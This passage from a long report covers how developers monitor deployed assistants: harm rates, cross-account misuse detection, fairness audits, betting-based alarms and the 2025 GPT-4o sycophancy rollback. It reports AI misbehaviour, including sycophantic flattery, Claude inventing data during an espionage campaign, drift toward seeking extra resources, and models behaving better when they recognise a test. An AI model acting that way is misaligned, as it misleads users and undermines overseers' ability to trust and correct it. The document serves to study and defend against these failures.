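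Companies have begun to publish separate figures for some age groups. OpenAI's first report on teenagers found that they spent an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. These figures don't measure how often teenagers were harmed. The charity Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's protections for teenagers with more than a dozen accounts of its own and reported that alerts to parents about conversations on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often came late or not at all. OpenAI disputes this, saying the testers may have finished before the parental controls were fully active.

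For most sensitive traits, a reasonable compromise is to monitor topics and settings continuously and to study user groups in a separate panel of volunteers. Panel members could state their own traits and agree to let researchers read their conversations, and they could leave at any time. Volunteers may differ from other users, so the rates of harm among them would not apply exactly to everyone. But the researchers could recruit enough people from small groups and use test accounts or synthetic profiles to investigate any difference they found.

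### Harm that conversations don't record

A transcript usually ends before the user acts on the advice. Someone may leave a job or a partner after talking to an assistant and never mention it. Even when a user does report a bad outcome, the transcript can't show what would have happened without the assistant. In the guidance study, 22% of people mentioned other sources of support, such as friends or professionals. Anthropic suggests interviewing users later to learn what they did.

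Some effects may appear only after many conversations, none of which looks harmful alone. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful than the other groups did. But they reported less satisfaction with their real social lives than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they did not spend less time with others.

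The difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure, but a judge model could not have found it in the transcripts, because the researchers measured it with surveys. The chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations, so the effect did not depend on personalisation.

Risk can also build up across conversations, which a system could detect by linking them. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short "safety summaries" that carry earlier warning signs into later conversations. The company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns, such as suicide or harm to others. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so a false warning could follow a user into later conversations. Linking conversations can also reveal coordinated misuse,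 which needs different methods.

The measured rate of harm can also fall because harmed users leave. Suppose 200 of an assistant's 10,000 users receive harmful answers every month. If half of those 200 stop using it, the rate falls from 2% to about 1% even though the assistant hasn't improved. The developer can detect this by following a fixed group of people, including those who leave, and asking why they left.

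User reports can include information that transcripts lack, such as what happened after the conversation. They can also reveal harms that the developer's definition omitted, which is part of Cha's argument for involving users in audits. But the number of reports is a poor measure of prevalence, because 50 reports could come from 100 cases of harm or from 5,000.

Reports are more useful for testing the judge. If human reviewers confirm that 150 reported conversations were harmful, and the judge had flagged 90 of them, its sensitivity on reported cases is 60%. The developer can then examine the 60 the judge missed and change the definition or the judge's instructions before the next estimate.

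## Finding misuse that shows only across conversations or accounts

Some misuse can't be found by judging conversations one at a time, even with a perfectly accurate judge model. In 2024, Anthropic noticed that many accounts were asking Claude for keywords on the same topic, to help websites rank higher in search results. According to the paper *Clio* (2024), none of these conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts broke them by working together to abuse the service.

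### Messages, accounts and groups of accounts

A developer can look for misuse in a message, a conversation, an account or a group of accounts. An account's history can change the meaning of an ordinary request. Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a user plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and that the user later asked it to polish status reports on the same campaign. Editing a report is normally harmless, but the earlier request shows that these reports were part of a covert campaign.

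Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian procurement manager who used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tenders. Each request seemed routine, but together they showed an effort to get around European trade controls.

A detector can also miss an operation by looking for the wrong kind of text. OpenAI announced on 8 October 2026 that it had banned accounts behind a covert Russian campaign in Latin America. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, and OpenAI seldom saw them produce campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

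Grouping accounts can reveal the scale of an operation. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to write fake political news in fixed batches. Each batch had 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, which is about 100 batches in total but only three or four per account.

Monitoring across conversations or accounts is more intrusive than checking single messages. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it drops the minimum group sizes that protect privacy in its research, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Looking for patterns also doesn't replace checking single messages. The *Clio* paper says the tool is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

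### The signals and their innocent explanations

Developers describe several signals that can connect apparently harmless activity. The table's examples come from Anthropic's September report, except for the matching posts, which come from an OpenAI report covered in Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026). The innocent explanations are hypothetical.

| Signal | Reported example | Possible innocent explanation |
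|---|---|---|
| Repeated structure | Political posts in batches of exactly 50 | A marketing agency reuses a template |
| Volume | Nearly 3 million exchanges in a day | A company processes its archive |
| Timing | Near-identical articles on a network of news sites within three minutes | Several sites carry the same agency story |
| Links between accounts | About 70 news sites on shared infrastructure | Unrelated customers use the same hosting company |
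| Matching output | Six X accounts post text that one ChatGPT account generated | People copy a post they like |

The person behind the batches of 50 posts, who was working in Kenya, used the same template to advertise shops, so nobody could tell political deception from marketing by the template alone.

Long sessions contain too much text for investigators to read in full. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes combining Clio and automated classifiers with hierarchical summarisation, in which a language model summarises pieces of activity and then summarises the summaries. An investigator can start with the overall summary and open the underlying conversations if it raises concerns. Reading the conversations matters because the model can omit an innocent purpose or misread sarcasm when it summarises. According to the *Clio* paper, Anthropic takes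 no automated action based on Clio's groups alone.

Leads also come from outside the developer's own systems. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after a tip from OpenAI. An investigation can then widen. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes one that began with AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a much broader influence operation built around a website.

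### Four cases

#### Keyword spam

Clio grouped the keyword requests by meaning, so it could connect them even when their wording differed. Anthropic's staff then investigated the accounts and removed them. The paper doesn't report how long the spam had been going on. Miles McCain, one of the paper's authors, says in Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* that generating keywords for a blog is fine, but doing so abusively across many free accounts is not.

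#### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. According to the report, the group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic said it detected suspicious activity in mid-September and spent about ten days tracing its extent, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second, which suggested automation.

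Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. Outside security researchers questioned how autonomous the attack had been. They also objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as internet addresses. Other defenders could have used these to check Anthropic's claims. Anthropic noted that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented data, so people still had to verify its results.

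The September 2026 report includes such indicators for many cases. The indicators let outsiders check part of the evidence, but only Anthropic can see the conversations.

#### A network of dating apps

A Chinese studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and play many of the people on them, although it advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 artificial personas talking to at least 25,000 people. The operation's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and the deception wasn't visible in any single exchange.

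Most of the accounts belonged to networks that resell access to Claude. Anthropic often catches these networks through its general checks for account abuse. It banned the accounts, including those of the studio's employees, and shared its findings with other AI developers and the app stores.

#### Copying a model's abilities

Anthropic also accuses operators affiliated with Alibaba of using Claude's answers to train Alibaba's models without permission. It counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or fewer than 860 a day per account. A business customer might send that many, but the requests shared a fixed instruction.

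When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to another pool. The company now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts instead of banning them one by one. The attribution to Alibaba comes from Anthropic, a competitor.

These cases don't show how common misuse is. Anthropic chose the September cases because they were notable or new. A separate Anthropic study of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity included only those with enough detail to analyse. Neither sample can show how much misuse goes unnoticed or how many legitimate users Anthropic bans by mistake.

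### Combining weak evidence

An investigator often has several weak signals instead of one decisive fact. The strength of a signal is its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often it appears in misusing accounts than in legitimate ones. If the signals are independent within each of these two groups, then

odds of misuse after the signals = odds before × product of the likelihood ratios.

Suppose one account in 10,000 is misusing an assistant. The developer tracks five signals, each of which appears in 60% of misusing accounts and 20% of legitimate ones, so each has a likelihood ratio of 3. An account with all five signals has its odds multiplied by 3⁵, or 243. The odds rise from 1/9,999 to 0.0243, a probability of about 2.4%, which is high enough to justify a closer look at the account but far too low to justify a ban.

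In practice, signals often have a common cause. A script, for example, can produce repeated structure, high volume and regular timing together. Suppose 10% of legitimate users and half of misusers run scripts, and each signal appears in 80% of scripted accounts of either kind. Without a script, each signal appears in about 13% of legitimate accounts and 40% of misusing ones. Each signal alone is still three times as likely under misuse, but all three together are much weaker evidence of misuse than they would be if the signals were independent. The table shows the results for a million accounts.

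| | Misusing accounts with all five signals | Legitimate accounts with all five signals | Chance that such an account is misusing the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals independent | 8 of 100 | 320 of 999,900 | 2.4% |
| Signals linked by scripts | 17 of 100 | 32,800 of 999,900 | 0.05% |

The true multiplier in the second row is about 5, nearly all of it because misusers are five times as likely to run a script. An investigator who multiplied the five ratios would get 243, because they would be counting much the same evidence five times.

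To avoid this, the developer can measure how often the whole combination occurs in accounts that people have reviewed, or treat signals with a common cause as one. Evidence of a different kind helps more. Suppose investigators find that an account's output matches posts by a network of fake profiles, and that such a match is 1,000 times as likely if the account is being misused as if it isn't. The match would raise the probability of misuse from 2.4% to 96% if the earlier signals were independent, but from 0.05% to only 34% if they were linked by scripts.

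### Who gets wrongly accused

A wrongful ban can cut someone off from their work, and a report to the authorities can do much greater harm. These errors are unlikely to affect all users equally, because some legitimate work resembles misuse. The *Clio* paper found that Anthropic's classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs, programmers asking about security, and players discussing combat in Dungeons & Dragons. The CV requests were probably flagged because CVs contain personal details, which also appear in attempts to track people.

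Scientists face a similar risk, because a biologist's questions about a dangerous virus may look the same whether the aim is a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In its biological case studies, it withheld the researchers' identities and did not assert that they intended harm.

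Links between accounts can also incriminate the wrong person. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group developing software for armed drones, but the group had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Criminals use stolen access keys, so their activity appears to come from the keys' owners.

Second-language writers who reuse prompts or paste in machine-translated text may trigger several signals at once, and so could disabled users who rely on scripts or templates. Anthropic's September report doesn't give false-alarm rates for these groups, so the size of the problem is unknown.

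A developer can reduce the harm by matching its response to the evidence. It might have a person review an account after several weak signals, restrict one risky function if concerns remain, and ban the account only with stronger evidence. Anthropic sometimes requires users to verify their identity. This is less drastic than an immediate ban, but it burdens people who lack documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous. Users also need a way to appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision.

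### Auditing the detector

To find out whether false alarms fall unevenly, an auditor calculates

false-alarm rate = legitimate accounts flagged / all legitimate accounts

for each group. The table gives an invented example in which people have reviewed every flag. Both groups have the same rate of misuse, and the detector finds all of it.

| Group | Accounts | Flagged | Misuse confirmed | Wrongly flagged | False-alarm rate |
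|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-language writers | 900,000 | 360 | 90 | 270 | 0.03% |
| Second-language writers | 100,000 | 160 | 10 | 150 | 0.15% |

The overall false-alarm rate is 0.04%, but the rate for second-language writers is about five times the rate for other users. Second-language writers hold 10% of the accounts and receive 36% of the wrongful flags. Comparing only the share of each group's flags that are wrong (75% and 94%) would understate this difference. That share also depends on how common misuse is in each group, so it could differ even if legitimate users in both groups were equally likely to be flagged.

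The auditor can again learn which accounts belong to which group from a panel of volunteers who state their own traits. Reviewers should not see the group label or the detector's score, because either could influence their decision. Appeals can reveal mistakes too, but people who struggle with the language may be less likely to appeal.

Matched pairs can help find the cause of a difference in flag rates. The auditor takes the histories of legitimate accounts and rewrites their messages in typical second-language English, keeping the requests, volume and timing the same. If the detector flags 2 of 1,000 original histories and 12 of the rewritten versions, the wording is probably the cause. The auditor can then keep the wording fixed and change the timing or the stated profession. To test how the detector links accounts, the auditor needs groups of synthetic accounts, including innocent groups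 such as a class of students working on the same assignment.

Staff also need to check for missed misuse, because a detector could have a low false-alarm rate simply because it flags almost nobody. Anthropic's classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material, which its rules prohibited. Staff can run test accounts that imitate known kinds of misuse in several languages and compare how many the detector flags in each language.

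The *Clio* paper describes a way to choose what to check using fewer resources. Anthropic had a language model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating for each topic with the share of conversations its classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, and the topics where they disagreed pointed to possible errors. Anthropic assumed the model's ratings were correct. An auditor checking for unfairness can't safely assume this, because the model and the classifiers might be biased against the same users. Some topics where the two agree therefore need human review as well.

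If the audit finds a large difference, removing or correcting the signal responsible is often better than setting a higher threshold for the affected group, because misusers could claim to belong to that group, especially if membership depends on something as easy to state as a profession. The developer would then repeat both tests. Suppose dropping a signal based on unusual wording lowers the false-alarm rate for second-language writers from 0.15% to 0.04%. In the example above, the detector would wrongly flag about 110 fewer legitimate users, but it would find 94 of 100 test accounts instead of 96.

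## Setting alarms that run continuously over many groups of users

An ordinary significance test is enough to estimate a rate of harm once, but a developer who wants to know as soon as the rate rises has to test repeatedly, and each test adds a chance of a false alarm. Suppose nothing is wrong and the developer uses the usual 5% threshold. If each day's conversations are tested separately, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. Testing all the data collected so far each time is safer, but 20 evenly spaced tests still raise a false alarm about 25% of the time. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer who keeps testing this way indefinitely is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

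*Who Drifted* (2026) measured the problem for a common kind of monitor, which compares a moving window of recent results with a baseline after every observation. When the data had not changed, it raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another. A betting test, which allows for repeated checks, raised one in 3% of runs and still detected 83 to 100% of the changes, depending on their type.

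### Evidence as a gambler's wealth

A betting test follows an imaginary gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets, before seeing each result, that something is wrong. The bets are set up so that she can't expect to profit if nothing is wrong. If something is wrong, well-chosen bets make her wealth grow. The alarm sounds when her wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the chance of a false alarm that the developer accepts, so an α of 5% means the alarm sounds at a wealth of 20.

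To see why this works, suppose nothing is wrong and the gambler stops as soon as she reaches 20. Her average final wealth can't exceed the 1 she started with. If she reached 20 more than 5% of the time, those cases alone would push the average above 1. The chance that she reaches 20 at any point in the monitor's life is therefore at most 5%, however often the developer checks. This is Ville's inequality, from 1939.

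### A worked alarm

Suppose a developer tolerates harm in 1% of conversations and wants to detect a rise to 3%. After each conversation, the test multiplies the gambler's wealth by

probability of the result if the rate is 3% / probability of the result if the rate is 1%.

A harmful conversation multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.03 / 0.01 = 3, and a harmless one multiplies it by 0.97 / 0.99, or about 0.98. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.98 = 1, so the gambler has no advantage. The table shows her wealth after 230 conversations.

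| Harmful conversations among 230 | Wealth |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 23 |
| 11 | about 2,000 |

If the true rate is 3%, the logarithm of her wealth grows by an average of 0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln(0.97 / 0.99), or about 0.0132, per conversation. Her wealth therefore takes roughly ln 20 / 0.0132, or 230, conversations to reach 20. The actual average is somewhat higher because the last harmful conversation usually pushes her wealth past 20.

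The time to an alarm depends heavily on the true failure rate. It falls to about 85 conversations at 5% and rises to about 1,500 at 2%. If the rate is above the tolerated 1% but below about 1.8%, wealth tends to shrink, so the alarm may never sound. Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by estimating the failure rate from earlier results and adjusting each bet to match. The guarantee still holds because each bet depends only on earlier results.

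A long healthy period also delays the alarm, because the gambler loses most of her wealth during it. After 2,000 conversations at a rate of 1%, she typically has about one hundred-millionth of her initial stake left. If the rate then rises to 3%, she needs about 1,600 conversations to reach 20 instead of 230. To limit this delay, the developer can divide the initial stake among bets that start at different times. For example, the developer could split it into 52 equal stakes, one for each week of a year. A bet that starts just as the rate rises must then grow by a factor of 52 × 20 = 1,040, which takes about 530 conversations. Zhou and colleagues use a version of this method in which a new bet can start at every observation.

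### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee requires that, whatever has happened so far, the chance of harm in the next conversation is at most 1% when nothing is wrong. An average of 1% isn't enough, because three harmful conversations in a row from one user can raise wealth from 1 to 27 and trigger an alarm even if the overall rate hasn't changed. Sampling one conversation per user removes this clustering. The tolerated rate must also allow for the judge model's errors, since the test counts wrongly flagged conversations as harmful.

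*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) shows that such assumptions can fail badly in practice. On real streams of forecasts, a related family of detectors sounded in all 135 runs at every threshold tested, although they were designed for a long average time between false alarms. The paper recommends running the deployed monitor on clean data and publishing the number of alarms. A developer could replay a month in which the system and the user population were stable. If a monitor with an α of 5% sounds in 12 of 40 independent replays, the developer needs to fix it before trusting any live alarm.

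*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) notes that a test for any change in a model's scores can raise an alarm when the error rate hasn't changed. Its alternative tests whether every version keeps its error rate within a stated allowance throughout a deployment. The operator can replace components during that time, and a single limit on false alarms covers the whole deployment.

### Comparing groups and comparing models

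An alarm can also test whether two groups receive equal treatment. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, take one result from each group at a time and multiply wealth by

1 + λ × (result in group A − result in group B),

where λ is the size and direction of the bet, which the test updates from earlier results. Count a harmful answer as 1 and a harmless one as 0. With λ at 0.3, harm only in group A multiplies wealth by 1.3, harm only in group B multiplies it by 0.7, and equal results leave it unchanged. If the true rates are 4% in A and 2% in B, an alarm at 20 takes about 870 pairs. If the rate rises to 10% in both groups, the bet remains fair and the alarm should stay silent, so a developer needs a separate alarm for the overall rate.

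Chugg and colleagues tested the betting method on credit, census and insurance data. An ordinary test repeated without correction was sometimes faster, but only when its false-alarm rate was above 50%. When corrected for repeated testing, it was usually slower than the betting method. The betting method can also ignore small gaps. It can use data that over-represent some people if the auditor knows or can bound the sampling probabilities and weights the results accordingly.

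*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of a model instead of two groups. The test sends the same prompt to both versions and scores both answers for some behaviour, such as toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier scores how the versions differ, and bets on the next pair. After each prompt, the test divides its wealth by exp(ε), where ε is the tolerance. At an ε of 0.0038, this divides wealth by about 45 over 1,000 prompts, so the alarm can be expected to trigger only if the versions differ by more than the tolerance.

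The researchers took that value from the measured difference between Llama 3 8B and the same model with different sampling settings, so they tolerated as much change as a user could cause by adjusting a setting. With no tolerance, the test detected nearly 80% of even the least altered models within 2,000 prompts, and its false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. In a translation experiment, the test detected the switch to a better translator in nearly all runs after 100 prompts, so an alarm can mean that the model has improved. Richter and colleagues caution that the test isn't designed to find highly isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger phrase that ordinary prompts never contain.

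### Many groups at once

A developer who runs 100 separate alarms, each with a 5% chance of sounding falsely, can expect up to five false alarms. The Bonferroni correction used earlier for matched pairs also works here. It raises the threshold for each group from 20 to 100 × 20 = 2,000, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5%. In the worked example, a group with a 3% rate then needs roughly 580 conversations to set off its alarm, instead of 230. Monitoring 10,000 groups would raise this only to about 930.

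Small groups cause longer delays than the correction does. If a group accounts for 2% of traffic, the developer must sample about 11,500 conversations at random to obtain 230 from that group, or about 29,000 to obtain 580. The developer can avoid this extra sampling by drawing directly from the group, if it can identify the group's conversations before judging them.

Pooling evidence from all groups can be faster than testing each group separately. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares four ways of pooling. The table applies them to the worked example, with 100 groups and one conversation from each group per round.

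| Method | Alarm sounds when | One group at 3%, the rest at 1% | All groups at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests | Any group's wealth reaches 2,000 | About 580 rounds | Roughly 110 rounds |
| Average | The groups' average wealth reaches 20 | About 580 rounds | No later than separate tests |
| Product | The groups' wealths multiplied together reach 20 | Probably never | About 3 rounds |
| Balanced | The mean of the average and the product reaches 20 | About 630 rounds | About 3 rounds |

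The product raises an alarm quickly when many groups have a problem, because each faulty group multiplies the evidence. When only one of the 100 groups is faulty, the losses on the other 99 outweigh the gains from that group. The balanced method is nearly as fast as the better of the other methods in both cases, so it suits a developer who doesn't know how widespread a fault will be.

Bharti and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 250 streams of data. When 75% of the streams had a fault, the product and balanced methods were fastest, typically raising an alarm within 50 steps. With faults in 30% of the streams, all four methods took about the same time. When very few streams had a fault, the product method had not raised an alarm after 1,000 steps, while the balanced method was nearly as fast as the separate tests. They also tested a medical image classifier on ten groups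 of images. Its predictions were noticeably biased for eight groups, and the product and balanced methods were fastest. After they corrected the predictions for all but one group, the separate tests and the average were fastest.

A pooled alarm shows that at least one group has a problem, but not which one. The developer can use the pooled test to detect a problem quickly and separate tests to find the affected groups, but must divide the 5% between the two kinds of test.

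The product also requires the groups' results to be independent in each round, and the results of overlapping groups are not. For example, if a conversation with a teenage student counts towards both "teenagers" and "students", a harmful one multiplies the product by 9 and a harmless one by 0.96. Even at the tolerated rate of 1%, the average multiplier is 1.04, so the gambler can expect to profit when nothing is wrong. Averaging the groups' wealths avoids this problem.

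#### Choosing where to look next

When checking a conversation is expensive, the auditor can use the results so far to choose which group to check next. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan, 2026) proves that the false-alarm guarantee still holds, as long as the auditor chooses before seeing the next result. The paper's method divides its samples between exploring all the groups and returning to the most informative one. In the long run, its evidence grows as fast as if the auditor had known the most informative group from the start.

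Zhou and colleagues go further by letting the auditor define the groups during the audit. They tested a system that extracts facts about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The automated auditor was not given the categories but learned to concentrate on those with low agreement. Across the experiments, some audits reached a conclusion after only about 20 observations.

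Passing such an audit means little if the auditor is bad at finding faults. In simulations with a planted weakness, auditors that followed fixed sampling plans often passed the faulty system. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat a pass as evidence only about the auditing strategy used, unless that strategy would eventually find any fault that exists. In that case, a pass is also evidence that the whole system is sound.

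### Drift that an overall score misses

Developers also have to decide which behaviours to monitor. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) shows how much can depend on this choice. A disposition is a stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting human oversight. Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice, varying the share of subtly harmful answers so that he knew how strong the cause of any drift was.

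A preliminary run on seven dispositions compared a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained entirely on harmful advice with the original model. The overall share of acceptable answers fell by only 2.6 percentage points, within the margin of error. But on questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would seek more resources than its task needed, the share fell by about 18 points. A developer who tracked only the overall score would have missed this change.

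Kaplan then wrote 30 new questions about self-interest, each in six wordings. He compared the harmfully trained versions with one trained only on correct advice, to separate the effect of the harmful content from the effect of further training. He tested Qwen3.5-9B both with and without step-by-step reasoning before it answered. The table gives the change in acceptable answers in percentage points.

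| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

Reasoning hid nearly all of the drift until harmful answers made up most of the training data. In a separate experiment with the 75% version, even a short burst of 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drift from 21 points to 5. The reasoning was about as acceptable as the answers, so the model did not appear to be concealing bad intentions. But an operator who later turned reasoning off to save money would expose users to behaviour that the original test had not detected. A monitor therefore needs to cover every reasoning setting in use.

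Kaplan also measured how small a change the test could detect. He sampled every version twice and compared the two samples, which should differ only by chance. For self-interest, the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 such comparisons, as expected by chance. With reasoning on, 30 questions were enough to detect a drift of about 3 points 80% of the time. With reasoning off, the answers varied more, and the smallest detectable drift was 6.5 to 8 points. Halving that figure would take four times as many questions. A better judge wouldn't help much, because most of the noise came from variation in the model's answers.

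Kaplan tested two models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and caused the drift deliberately, so his study doesn't show how often updates to commercial assistants cause similar changes. His intervals also suit a single comparison, so a developer who repeats the comparison after every update could instead use the paired answers in a betting test.

### Has the model changed, or have its users?

A live alarm can sound when the mix of topics changes, even if the model is the same as before. Suppose 10% of conversations are about relationships and 5% of those involve harm, compared with 0.5% of conversations on all other topics. The overall rate of harm is 0.95%. If relationships grow to 30% of conversations, the overall rate rises to 1.85%. It would rise by the same amount if the mix of topics stayed the same but the model became harmful in 14% of relationship conversations, so the overall rate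 can't be used to tell a change in topics from a change in the model.

An audit with a fixed set of prompts and user profiles can distinguish a change in the model from a change in its users. The developer repeats it at regular intervals and compares the answers with those from a baseline version. In the example, 200 relationship prompts typical of real use would yield about 10 harmful answers if only the users had changed, and about 28 if the model had.

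| Live rate of harm | Rate on fixed prompts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Steady | Users, their requests or their stored memories have changed, or the fixed prompts miss the fault |
| Rises | Rises | The system has changed |
| Steady | Rises | The system has changed, but the affected requests are rare or a shift among users offsets the effect |

The comparison works only if everything else stays fixed. Kaplan found differences of up to about 3 points when he ran the same model on different server instances, so both versions should run on the same instance. The same judge should also score both sets of answers. Its errors then tend to cancel out, even if the judge is less capable than the model, unless the change is entirely of a kind the judge can't detect. An outside auditor who can't rerun an old version can store its answers and score them again.

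Fixed prompts also go out of date, because users bring new requests and developers may train later models on the prompts. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, and two judge models rated Kaplan's questions as very test-like. A developer can keep the prompts secret, draw some from real conversations with permission, and replace a few at a time. Running old and new prompts together for a while shows whether the replacement has changed the measured rate.

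### Choices that statistics cannot make

The betting test limits false alarms for whatever hypothesis the developer chooses, but somebody still has to decide how much harm to tolerate. A 1% rate might be acceptable for unwanted flattery but would not be for bad answers to suicidal users. Setting the tolerance close to the true rate also delays the alarm. When Chugg and colleagues compare two groups, the waiting time is roughly proportional to one over the square of the amount by which the gap between the groups exceeds the tolerance. If the true gap is 4 points, raising the tolerance from 2 points to 3 makes the alarm take about four times as long.

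The developer also has to choose the groups, because a fault that affects only users over 80 may not trigger an alarm that covers everyone over 60. The developer can divide the 5% unequally among the groups. In the example with 100 groups, a high-risk group could get 1% and the other 99 could share the remaining 4%. The high-risk group's alarm would then take about 350 conversations instead of 580, while the others would take about 590.

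The choice of baseline matters most when a system changes slowly. If the rate of harm rises by 0.3 points every month and the developer always compares it with the previous month's, no single change may look serious, yet the rate will have risen by 3.6 points after a year. Comparing with a fixed version, such as the one that passed the original safety tests, would show the full increase. But the fixed version may itself have had too high a rate, which this comparison would miss, so the developer also needs a limit on the rate itself.

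The developer must also decide whether an alarm should sound when only the users have changed. If more people in distress start using an assistant, more of them may receive harmful answers even though the model is no worse. An alarm on the fixed prompts would miss this additional harm. The developer can run one alarm on live conversations and another on the fixed prompts, each with a 2.5% limit on the chance of a false alarm. Both thresholds then rise from 20 to 40, and the live alarm in the worked example takes about 280 conversations to sound instead of 230.

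## Tracing an alarm to its cause and recording the fix

An alarm and a fixed set of test prompts can together show that a system has changed, but not why. The cause may be a new reward, a batch of training data, an instruction given to the model, or several of these. OpenAI has published accounts of investigating two such changes in ChatGPT, a sycophantic update and a habit of mentioning goblins. It withdrew the sycophantic update within days but could name only probable causes. OpenAI took months to trace the goblin habit to a particular reward.

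### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

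The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

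Changes that look harmless one at a time can cause a fault together. Suppose the original reward for a sycophantic answer is 0.5 points lower than for an honest one, and each of three changes raises it by 0.2 points. The table shows the result of full optimisation with β at 0.1, starting from a policy that gave both answers equally often.

| Changes included | Lead of the sycophantic answer | Share of sycophantic answers afterwards |
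|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | 0.7% |
| One | −0.3 | 4.7% |
| Two | −0.1 | 27% |
| Three | +0.1 | 73% |

Adding each change to the old version separately raises sycophancy by only 4 points, but removing one change from the finished version lowers it from 73% to 27%. OpenAI published no such comparison and called its explanation an early assessment.

OpenAI's pre-release tests had not revealed the problem. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed datasets, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares the results with those for the old one. These users seemed to like the update. But A/B tests usually include thumbs-up ratings among their measures, and the update had added a reward based on the same ratings. If users give more thumbs-ups to flattering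 answers, a more flattering model will score higher on both the reward and the A/B test.

Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. A team can quickly test such an impression by having testers compare pairs of answers without knowing which version produced each one. Suppose they judge the new version's answer more flattering in 40 of 50 pairs. If the two versions were equally flattering, the chance of a split at least that uneven would be less than 1 in 10,000.

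After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned to let volunteers try some versions early, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

### How the creature words spread

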